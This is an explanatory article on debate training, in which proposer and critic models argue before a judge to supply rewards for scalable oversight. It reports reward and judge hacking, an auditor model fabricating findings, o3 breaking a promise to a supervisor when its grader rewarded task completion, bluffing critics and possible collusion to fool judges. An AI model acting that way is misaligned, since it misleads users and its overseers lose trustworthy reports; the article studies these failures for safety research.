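# Debate training for AI systems: proposer, critic and judge, and testing the method before a reinforcement learning run

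## What is debate training, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Debate training is a method for training AI systems in which two models argue over a piece of work in front of a judge. One model, the proposer, gives a solution to a task. The other, the critic, responds, usually by arguing that the solution is wrong. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether the solution is correct, and both models learn from the verdict. The judge can be a person, though in training experiments it is normally another AI model. Debate training is meant to let a judge supervise models more capable than itself, on work that it could not reliably check alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the idea in 2018. By 2026 Google DeepMind and others were using it to train large language models.

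### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model that can already write fluent text attempts a task, usually several times with different results. Something gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over many tasks. At this stage, the reward is the only thing that conveys what the developers want, so the training does not teach any quality the reward leaves out.

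For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the last line of a mathematics solution with the known answer, or by running code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most work can't be checked this way, and code can be only partly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies a Google DeepMind paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a coding agent should write code that is maintainable as well as passing the tests, and should not tamper with the tests to pass them. They call such requirements "fuzzy". The requirements for good writing and open-ended research are entirely fuzzy.

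People can partly fill the gap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. According to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), those preferences can reflect an answer's length, its persuasiveness, or its agreement with the annotator's own views, as well as its quality. People are also slow. A single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Brown-Cohen and Kenton think it hopeless to get quick human judgements of attempts that long.

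So developers use an AI judge, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) suggest that RLAIF could become the dominant way to train models on tasks without known answers, with each generation of models judging the next. The judge would then normally be weaker than the model it scores.

The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes it as giving a good feedback signal for work that one can neither do nor check oneself, such as a long public policy report whose science the reader does not understand. Some definitions cover only systems more intelligent than humans. A broader definition covers a less capable evaluator overseeing a more capable model, which makes experiments possible today because a small model can stand in for the outmatched human. In a 2026 interview with the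 careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving described the leading laboratories' alignment plans as character training, some version of scalable oversight, and a lot of monitoring.

### Learning to convince the judge

Suppose a tenant gives a model her forty-page lease and asks whether she can leave early. One answer explains that the break clause is ambiguous and that she may owe two months' rent. Another says yes without qualification and cites clause 14, although that clause is about pets. A judge that reads both answers but doesn't check the lease carefully will find the second clearer and better supported, and will score it higher. Training on these scores then makes confident but misleading answers more likely, for this lease and for other documents. This can happen without anyone telling the model to mislead tenants, and without the model planning to.

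This is judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. It is one kind of reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. Human judges are vulnerable to it too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI systems that learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases. Judge hacking is hard to deal with because the judge's scores keep rising while the true quality of the work stalls or falls. A developer who has no answer key sees only the scores, and so cannot tell when to stop.

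Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried rewarding it for how concerning its findings looked, and then for results on models in which they had planted a behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established.

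There is also evidence that RL can turn a model towards its grader as such. The difficulty in showing this is that a model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader behave identically for as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents the grader prefers some feature *f* of computer code (a particular way of writing a loop, say) and the developer prefers its opposite. The second copy's documents reverse the two. The measure is the difference in how often the copies' code shows the feature:

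grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the developer does not − rate of *f* when the developer prefers *f* and the grader does not

The gap would be 1 for a model that always followed the grader, −1 for one that always followed the developer, and 0 for one that ignored both. The researchers applied the test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from an RL run that had no safety training, and the gap trended upward during the run.

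The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also applies this test to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. These results come from one model's training run, and the strength of the trend varied across the coding tests, but the difference between 9% and 87% is hard to attribute to noise.

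Debate training keeps the incentive to please the judge but tries to change what pleasing the judge requires. It therefore does not address one of Højmark and colleagues' worries, that a model that tracks its grader may misbehave where no grader is present, even if the grader was perfect during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton have a narrower aim. An agent that repeatedly earns reward by getting around what the user intended may come to act as though the ends justify the means, and they hope that a judge who catches more such cases will reinforce fewer of them.

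### The proposal of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a model can imitate them. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge the result. In the hardest tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is good even after seeing it, because the flaw is too subtle. For these tasks, the paper proposes training AI systems to point out the flaws. An alleged flaw may also be mistaken, so another system gets to reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point that a person can settle.

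In their version, two agents each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), and the agents learn by self-play, competing repeatedly as AlphaZero did to master Go. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. The first agent says Alaska and the second says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of dispute the agents chose, rather than every consideration for and against both places, and each agent had reason to pick the other's weakest point.

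Debate depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper supports this claim with an argument from complexity theory, but leaves whether it holds in any particular setting to be tested by experiment. The paper's own experiment was small because the language models of 2018 could not argue. Two agents disputed which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. The agents in this first debate experiment chose their pixels by search and did not learn.

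OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, presented debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals. It acknowledged that the players might not reach correct statements and that debate would take more computation than training a model to answer directly.

### Training, and discussion at run time

"Debate" also names a different technique. In multi-agent debate, as *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes it, several models propose solutions to the same question and revise them after reading each other's. The models collaborate at run time to produce a revised answer. Developers can train models to do this better, but the models still have to hold a discussion for each new question.

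In debate training, the exchange exists to produce a reward, and developers can drop it once training is over. Irving and colleagues noted that a deployed system can stop as soon as it has stated its answer. In the proposer-critic version, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment and discard the critique and any rebuttal (a further turn in which the proposer answers the critique). They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts. On their account, the method can be working as intended even if the critic lies, so long as the proposer's first answers are correct and aligned. That is a demanding condition, because a critic that persuades the judge to reject correct solutions corrupts the reward the proposer learns from.

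Developers could also run whole debates after deployment to check a model they don't fully trust. Brown-Cohen and Kenton regard this as a secondary use, because a debate is informative only if both sides are trying to win, and two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

### Two measures of success

Because only the proposer's answer survives, the natural test of debate training is proposer accuracy, or how often the solution is correct. Judge accuracy, or how often the verdict is correct, can be low even when training pushes the proposer towards correct solutions. Suppose the proposer makes four attempts at one problem, two right and two wrong, and a harsh critic has led the judge to give them all low scores. The right attempts score 0.4 and 0.3 out of 1, and the wrong ones score 0.1 each. If anything below 0.5 counts as a rejection, the judge has rejected all four and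 its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. But training still favours the right attempts because they scored higher than the wrong ones. Conversely, if a proposer is always wrong and the judge rejects every solution, judge accuracy is perfect even though the proposer is useless.

Much of the earlier research reported judge accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained their debaters but assigned each one an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time, so training could not improve the debaters' choice of answer. The research group Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), treats proposer accuracy as the figure that matters for training. Judge accuracy is still worth watching. The judge in the example above was pessimistic but ranked the answers correctly; a judge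 whose accuracy is falling may well get the ranking wrong next.

Proposer accuracy means little without a baseline. The usual one is proposer-only training, which uses the same tasks and the same judge but no critic, and so shows what the critic adds. Another comparison is consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer to the judge unopposed. Carro and colleagues assign the consultant an answer, true or false, and let the judge question it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) uses an open form, in which the proposer defends its own answer. If debate beats consultancy, the judge is benefiting from the opposition and not merely from hearing more explanation.

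RLVR, which trains the same proposer on the known answers, serves as an approximate ceiling, on the assumption that an AI judge can hardly give a better signal than the answer key. The ceiling is approximate partly because an answer key also rewards right answers reached by bad reasoning. The experiments need known answers to check whether the judge's rewards were right. This confines most of them to mathematics, code and logic puzzles, the tasks that need debate least.

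### The cost of finding a good design

A debate run requires many decisions that an ordinary RL run does not, such as how many turns there are, who speaks last, what each player may see, how long a critique can be, and which model judges and by what standard. The critic can learn alongside the proposer or remain a static critic, which only follows a prompt. Irving, in the same interview, speaks of a huge space of possible algorithms for scalable oversight. These choices can strongly affect the results. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, their critic was soon winning almost every debate.

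Each attempt to get debate training right requires a long training run. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three-quarters to keep two-player training stable, and used only half of each batch to improve the proposer's solutions, so debate took longer than proposer-only training to reach its best accuracy. Arcadia Alignment therefore proposes first testing designs on existing frontier models without further training, by sampling many answers and critiques and selecting those that score best. The question is whether such tests can show which designs are worth a full training run.

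## How does one debate become a reward for the proposer and the critic?

The proposer and critic write their turns in a fixed order, the judge gives a verdict, and the training code converts that verdict into a separate number for each player. A short mathematics debate from Kenton and colleagues, taken about 60% of the way through a training run, shows what the turns look like.

### One debate, turn by turn

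We need to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio.

The proposer writes y for log₂ x, so the terms are y, 1 + y/2 and (2 + y)/3. In a geometric sequence the square of the middle term equals the product of the outer two, so y² − 4y − 12 = 0. This gives y = 6 or y = −2, so x is 64 or 1/4. The proposer checks both values. The first gives 6, 4 and 8/3, with a ratio of 2/3, and the second gives −2, 0 and 0, with a ratio of 0. It also tests x = 1, where the first term is zero, and rules it out.

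The critic declares the solution wrong. It objects that the proposer called the squaring rule valid only when the first term is not zero, then applied the rule to every y, and so never proved that 64 and 1/4 are the only answers. This is a bluff. Only x = 1 makes the first term zero, and the proposer had already excluded it. The judge works through the algebra and rules for the proposer. (The critic missed a better line of attack: some textbooks don't accept −2, 0, 0 as a geometric sequence at all, because they require a non-zero ratio.)

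Some protocols add a rebuttal before the verdict. In this debate, the proposer could have used it to point out that it had checked the one disputed case.

In this set-up, the proposer and the critic each reason at length in a private section before writing text that the others can see. The critic sees the question and the proposer's visible solution. The judge sees the question, the solution and the critique, and reasons before it votes. None of them sees the reference answer, which the researchers keep for measuring accuracy.

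Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' private reasoning to save money, and its critics then searched for flaws in front of the judge. A critic would announce a flaw, work through it, find that it wasn't one, and move on to another. By the time it reached a real mistake, the judge had good reason to distrust it. Irving and colleagues had suggested making debaters' thinking less private by giving each agent access to the other's internal activations from earlier turns. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, if not to refute.

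### Turning the verdict into a number

One way to score a debate is to ask the judge for a single word. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so when the question is whether the solution is correct, the researchers can read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" without waiting to see which one the model picks. Arcadia Alignment uses this formula:

judge score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

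If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.42 and "no" 0.18, the score is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. The other 0.40 is on tokens that aren't "yes" or "no" in the required form, and the division removes it. This takes only one pass through the judge, but the judge can't reason before it answers. The researchers also need a model whose probabilities they can read, which is why Arcadia Alignment used openly available judges.

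One of its examples shows how far a critique can move such a score. The task was to write a program that computes the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula, N × M × (N × M + N − 1), that fits the sample answer printed with the problem. One critique tried several small cases, concluded that the formula held in all of them "accidentally", and insisted that it must fail somewhere. The judge score with that critique was 0.59. Another critique tried two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, calculated the true answer as 4, and brought the score down to 0.0.

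The formula does fail in that case, but the true answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first tip and then four on average to reach the other. The successful critique reached the right conclusion through faulty arithmetic. The unsuccessful one tried the same case and miscalculated the answer as 6. So even a score of exactly zero measures only how sure the judge was, and the judge can be very sure for a bad reason.

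Kenton and colleagues let the judge reason first and then name a winner. They sample this verdict eight times independently and use the share of the votes:

proposer's reward = votes for the proposer / 8

critic's reward = 1 − proposer's reward

If six of eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Generating eight reasoned verdicts takes far more compute than generating one token, and eight votes allow only nine different scores, which makes it harder to pick the best of many solutions. Arcadia Alignment notes that with five votes per solution, many solutions could tie at five out of five. The votes are also noisy. If the judge would favour a solution 75% of the time, an eight-vote score is typically off by about 0.15, while a single vote can only give 0 or 1.

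Kenton and colleagues adjust these rewards for a few things unrelated to the verdict. For instance, they reduce the reward when a critique or rebuttal exceeds its word limit, and replace it entirely with −1 when a player fails to mark off its private reasoning properly.

### Why the two rewards add up to one

Apart from those penalties, the two rewards always sum to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward turns 0.75 and 0.25 into +0.25 and −0.25, which is the zero-sum form of the 2018 proposal. The best strategies are the same in both versions. Because the critic gains whatever the proposer loses, the critic has a reason to raise the flaws that the proposer would rather not discuss.

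Irving and colleagues considered softening this by rewarding both players when both are honest, but thought it would make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that the training code could apply, so the players could collude on false statements that sound consistent. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments and found that this worked no better than proposer-only training.

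The scores could still be all-or-nothing, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Irving and colleagues explain the problem with this by analogy with Go, where only winning counts, so a player who is behind starts risky fights. Suppose a proposer has been caught in an error. A candid rebuttal would leave the judge score at 0.4. A bluff would have a 30% chance of raising it to 0.9 and would otherwise drop it to 0.1, for an average of 0.34. If the proposer needs more than 0.5 to win, all-or-nothing scoring favours the bluff, because it wins 30% of the time and a candid rebuttal always loses. Using the judge score itself as the reward favours the candid rebuttal, which has the higher average. They add that gambling is not always bad, since a losing agent may look for a subtle argument that turns out to matter.

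The threshold causes the problem here. A single random vote is also all-or-nothing, but if the judge favours the proposer 40% of the time, the proposer's average reward is 0.4, the same as the graded score. The single vote therefore gives the same incentive with more noise. A majority verdict over eight votes would bring the threshold back.

### From rewards to learning

A reward of 0.5 means little by itself. On an easy problem it is a poor result and on a hard one it may be the best the model has managed. The training algorithm therefore compares several attempts at the same problem. In the simplest version it subtracts their mean reward from each, and the difference is called the advantage:

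advantage = reward − mean reward of attempts in the same role

Suppose the proposer's rewards for four solutions are 0.75, 0.25, 1.0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.625, so the advantages are +0.125, −0.375, +0.375 and −0.125. The update makes the text of the first and third solutions more likely and that of the second and fourth less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The fourth solution becomes less likely even though it won half the judge's votes, because the model's average reward on this problem is higher than 0.5.

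The mean has to be taken within the same role because, in a constant-sum game, the rewards of both players together always average 0.5. If the critic is winning nearly every debate, the proposer's four solutions might score 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0. Measured against the proposer's own mean of 0.15, the best solution has an advantage of +0.15 and the worst −0.15, so the proposer can learn which was better. Measured against 0.5, all four advantages are negative, so the update discourages even the best solution and reinforces every critique, including the weakest.

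Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, met this problem when they trained language models to play tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against themselves. Moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, so the two roles have different expected rewards even for equally good players. They kept a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracted it from that role's rewards. Without the separate averages, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty thinking sections. Debate has the same imbalance between roles, but a debate run may not fail in the same way, because its rewards depend on persuading a judge and the rewards in these games were decided by the rules.

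*Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which uses the same technique, describes updates based on a shared average as biased. Liu and colleagues treat the problem mainly as variance, which seems more accurate because subtracting any fixed number from all the rewards leaves the expected update unchanged. With only a few samples, though, a badly chosen number can add enough noise to hide the difference between a good solution and a bad one.

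### One model in two roles

The proposer and the critic are usually the same model. Kenton and colleagues train one set of weights with a different prompt for each role, and both roles contribute to every update. This saves memory and keeps the players evenly matched. Irving and colleagues regard an even match as essential because a much stronger proposer could tell lies that the critic cannot refute. As the model improves in one role, it becomes a better opponent for itself in the other. However, equal ability does not make the roles equally easy, and finding something to criticize may be easier than writing a solution that withstands criticism.

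Kenton and colleagues suspect that when the proposer and critic share weights, learning one role may interfere with learning the other, though separate weights would double the memory needed. The shared weights are also later used to serve users, so if training rewards the critic for misleading objections, the model might also mislead when it isn't prompted as the critic.

The judge's weights stay frozen, so only the proposer and critic learn. A given solution and critique therefore earn the same score on average throughout the run, which makes the reward easier to interpret. But the judge's mistakes also stay the same, and a player that discovers one can keep exploiting it.

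### Training one turn at a time

A debate with a rebuttal has three turns and one verdict. If the proposer wins, the credit might belong to a good solution, a poor critique or a clever rebuttal, and the verdict alone cannot settle which. Kenton and colleagues handle this with a method they call prefix-then-diverge:

1. For each problem, the training code picks one of the turns at random.
2. The model plays the turns before it once. These form a fixed prefix.
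3. At the chosen turn, the model writes several independent responses.
4. The model continues each version to the end of the debate, writing any later turns once, and the judge scores it.
5. The algorithm updates the model only on the responses at the chosen turn.

Suppose the code picks the critique. The model writes one solution and four critiques of it, which leave the judge score at 0.75, 0.5, 0.875 and 0.375. The critic's rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.625. Their mean is 0.375, so the advantages are −0.125, +0.125, −0.25 and +0.25. Because all four critiques address the same solution, none gets a higher reward for having an easier solution to criticize. If each critique addressed a different solution, the critic would earn high rewards simply for being given wrong answers.

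The method isolates the effect of a critique better than that of a solution. When the code picks the first turn, the model writes several solutions, but each gets only one critique, so a bad solution can do well because its critique happened to be weak. Adding turns also reduces the share of examples that train the solution, the only part users will see. That share falls from half with a solution and a critique to a third when there is also a rebuttal.

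### Which side each player argues

Developers also have to decide whether to assign each debater a side or let it choose, which affects what the model practises. In the older experiments, researchers assigned the answers, so a model could spend half of its training defending answers it had no reason to believe. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argues for letting the model choose, even if it may be scheming against its overseers, provided that developers train it to give the most convincing answer and justification it can. A model trained this way should choose the side that is easiest to defend to the judge, which may not be the true one.

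In most proposer-critic designs, the proposer picks its own answer and the critic has to oppose it. Arcadia Alignment's prompt includes the line "You are forbidden from conceding." A critic with these instructions will object to every solution, right or wrong, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects and has to weigh the content of the objection. Kenton and colleagues warn their judge that the critic is instructed to find flaws even in correct solutions.

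They also tried a gentler prompt, which made the critic an "Honest Broker" with a duty to confirm any solution it found to be correct. But the reward discouraged this, because endorsing a correct solution raises the proposer's score and lowers the critic's. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It learned to nitpick, just as a critic with an openly adversarial prompt did. Developers who want a critic that can agree probably have to change the reward.

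*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a format in which the critic commits to "agree" or "disagree" before anyone makes a speech, and both players can win or both can lose. The judge can therefore learn something from the critic's agreement. But the players' rewards no longer add up to a constant, which removes the protection against collusion. A critic that can share in the proposer's win might learn to back whatever the judge is already inclined to believe. The experiments involved no training, so they can't show whether that would happen.

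### One proposal or two

In the 2018 proposal, both agents gave an answer and the judge compared the two answers. This rewards a proposer for being better than its opponent rather than for being right. The reward also depends on the answers differing in quality, but two copies of one model often do equally well. In Elasky and Nakasako's two-proposal debates between copies of GPT-5-mini on Python programming tasks, both copies were right in 82% of the rounds.

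The judge, a smaller GPT-5 model, did badly after debates in which both copies were wrong, though it was free to reject both programs. It reached the correct verdicts only 11% of the time, compared with 62% when each proposer had argued for its own program without engaging the other. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to the judge watching two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluding that one of them must be right. This is a serious weakness of the format, because an overseer most needs to catch the cases where both answers are wrong.

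Comparing solutions without any debate also did poorly. Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. The proposer learned to exploit this judge faster than it did a judge that scored one solution at a time, apparently because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. With a single proposal, the judge has to decide whether the solution is correct, and can reject it.

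### Who speaks last

The last speaker can make claims that the other side has no chance to answer. If the debate ends with the critique, the critic can invent a flaw or misquote the solution, and only the judge can catch it. If it ends with a rebuttal, the proposer can likewise dismiss a sound objection. A rebuttal penalizes critiques that the proposer can refute, but it also trains the proposer to defend its first answer when that answer is wrong.

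Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies for when the order of turns gives one player an advantage. The judge could read two debates on the same question with the order reversed, which doubles the amount it has to read. This suits two debaters with rival answers better than a proposer and a critic, since a critique can't come before the solution. Another remedy borrows komi from Go, where the second player receives 6.5 points to make up for moving second. Komi requires a judge that gives graded scores, because points can't be added to a bare verdict. If the player with the higher adjusted score took the whole reward, komi could change the result of a close debate. If the graded score is itself the reward and each role has a separate mean, komi would have no effect, because adding the same bonus to all of a player's rewards raises their mean equally and leaves each reward's distance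 from the mean unchanged.

The separate means already correct for one side being moderately and consistently stronger, but they can't help when it is overwhelmingly stronger. If every solution scores 0.0, every advantage is zero and the proposer learns nothing, so designers may have to limit the stronger side directly, as Kenton and colleagues did with word limits.

The players can also write at the same time. In Elasky and colleagues' format, the proposer first gives its solution, and then both players write two rounds of speeches without seeing what the other is writing in that round. Neither side has the last word, because neither can reply to the final speeches. However, a player can answer an argument only in the next round, and has to guess what its opponent will say next. Irving and colleagues expected simultaneous turns to be noisier and possibly harder to learn.

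### Ruling on the answer or on the reasoning

The judge also needs to know what counts as correct. Kenton and colleagues tell their judge to decide only whether the proposer's final answer is right. This instruction decides the debate about logarithms, because the critic objected to the argument, and even a valid objection would not have changed the answers, 64 and 1/4. If the judge had been told to require sound reasoning throughout, the same objection would have had a better chance of succeeding, and critics would have more reason to look for small gaps in correct solutions.

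Ruling on the answer alone is less prone to that, but it makes the judge's job harder. A flaw in the reasoning does not prove that the answer is wrong, so a judge that accepts the critic's point may still have to solve the problem itself. This happened in another of their debates, over the minimum value of an expression. The critic pointed out that the proposer's minimum relied on a value that the variables cannot reach. The judge agreed, tried several ways to find the true minimum, failed, and ruled for the critic. Debate is appealing largely because checking one disputed step should be easier than solving the whole problem, and ruling on the final answer loses some of that advantage.

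It also lets a proposer earn full reward for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, as grading against an answer key would. Kenton and colleagues use instructions that fall between the two rules. They tell the judge to treat a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, since the proposer might cite results that do not exist. They also tell the proposer that both its reasoning and its answer will be critical to the decision.

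## Why would winning a debate require being right?

Debate training teaches the proposer to write solutions that win. This helps only if the winning solutions are correct, including on tasks where the judge could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one by itself. The theoretical case starts from Irving and colleagues' premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer needs further false statements to support it, and the critic only has to reduce one of them to a claim the judge can check.

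### Narrowing a claim to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are below 16, and the correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check the whole range. The proposer claims there are seven.

1. The proposer has to say how its seven primes divide between the numbers 0 to 7 and the numbers 8 to 15. It says four and three. The first count is right, so the critic challenges the second.
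2. The proposer divides those three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The critic challenges the range from 12 to 15, which contains only 13.
3. The proposer claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. The critic challenges the last pair.
4. The proposer has to name the prime, and says 15. The judge divides 15 by 3 and rules for the critic.

The proposer could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but it couldn't get rid of it, because if the parts add up to a wrong total, at least one part is wrong. A proposer that correctly says six has no false part for the critic to attack. Each round halves the range, so about thirty rounds are enough for all the numbers up to a billion, and the judge still tests only one number.

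Arguments in words are harder to divide, but Irving and colleagues think something similar can work. Suppose the dispute is over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The critic says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the debate narrows to one inference. Both sides accept that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. The critic denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the critic is wrong, and the critic can't move on to another line because it said this was the first mistake. They concede that readers may feel uneasy about this, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks like a valid inference.

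### What optimal play can decide

Irving and colleagues generalize the prime example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. They ask which problems H can decide with different kinds of help.

With no help, H can decide the problems in the class P. If one AI supplies a solution x and H only checks it, H can decide those in NP, which include many problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Adding a critic that supplies an objection y gives a longer condition, in which q is the question:

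there is a solution x such that, for every critique y, H(q, x, y) accepts

Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the resulting class of problems is PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating condition. The proposer chooses the "there is" terms and the critic chooses the "for every" terms, and the condition is true exactly when the proposer can win whatever the critic does.

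Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an extension called cross-examination. A debater may erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether some proposition is true. The answer carries over into the main debate. This raises the theoretical limit from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP.

These results require debates with many turns. A debate with one solution and one critique reaches only the two-turn level, far below PSPACE. A critic with one turn couldn't have narrowed the dispute over the prime count to a single number, because the proposer would never have had to say how its total divides up. In that format, the critique has to contain something the judge can check.

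### What the theorem leaves out

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". The theorem assumes players with unlimited computing power. In the prime example, the proposer had to know the count for every range, and the critic had to know which half was false. Working these out requires a very large amount of computation as the range grows.

The theorem also assumes optimal play, which training can only approximate, and it doesn't show that nearly optimal players are nearly honest. The paper describes a cycle that could prevent training from even approximating optimal play. Both players learn to be honest, they forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

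Some questions don't break down into steps that are individually right or wrong. In a weather simulation with chance at every step, a dishonest proposer can choose chance events that are each plausible but lead to an extremely unlikely outcome. The critic then has no false step to point to. Conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence raise a related difficulty, because the critic can always find one that proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that the critic can attack a weak point only if the proposer has overstated it. They expect human judges to find such debates difficult.

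Finally, the judge needs some facts that neither side can fake. For example, a debate about how a coin landed can't help the judge if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified a more specific problem in 2020. They had been running debates between people, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions from the book *Thinking Physics* (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). The problem is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with the computing power available. The proposer breaks a false claim into subclaims, only one of which is wrong, and may be no better than the critic at telling which one.

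*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses the example of testing whether a number is prime. A computer can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime. The factors of 91 (7 and 13) are easy to find, but if the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, a computer can run the test almost instantly, while finding either factor is infeasible.

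Suppose the proposer claims that such a number is prime. It splits the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a divisor. The critic knows from the remainder test that one of the ten subclaims is false, but it can't tell which. If it challenges one at random, it will be wrong nine times out of ten. When it is wrong, the debate narrows to a number that really isn't a divisor, and the judge rules for the proposer, whose false claim was easier to make than to refute.

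In this case the critic could still win by showing the judge the remainder test, but it couldn't if its doubt came from something the judge couldn't repeat, such as a pattern learned from thousands of similar arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* accepts that, in the worst case, judges could decide only those debates in which one side gives positive proof, which would make the method less powerful. Nobody knows how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice. Irving has written that the experiments since 2020 were too underpowered to detect them.

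### Limiting the work of the honest side

A misplaced comma in a legal contract can cost a company millions, so every passage has to be right, but no developer can pay lawyers to read thousands of complete contracts as training examples. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols for such cases that limit both the honest debater's work and the number of human judgements.

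The debaters argue about a written record of the reasoning, and the human judges only a small part of it. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T. For a million steps, T log T is about 20 million with base-2 logarithms. In the 2018 version, according to the paper, the honest debater needs unlimited computation, and the number of human judgements grows polynomially with T. The new guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. It also covers human judgements that vary at random, and the researchers checked the main theorem for that case with the proof assistant Lean.

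The theory also gives a reason for having two competing players. Complexity theorists have long known how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but their methods need a mathematical definition of every step. Fairness in a clause has no such definition, so a computer can only ask a person. The main theorems about a single prover no longer hold when a computation includes calls to a black box such as a person's judgment, but competition between provers makes efficient checking possible again.

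The protocols still require a lot of the debaters, who must accurately predict what a human would say about any step and write out their reasoning in a form that a person with enough time could confirm. A model that picks a promising experiment because it resembles many earlier successes may have no such reasoning to write down. The guarantee does not cover the ten ranges of divisors either, because a full check would mean trying far more numbers than the critic could.

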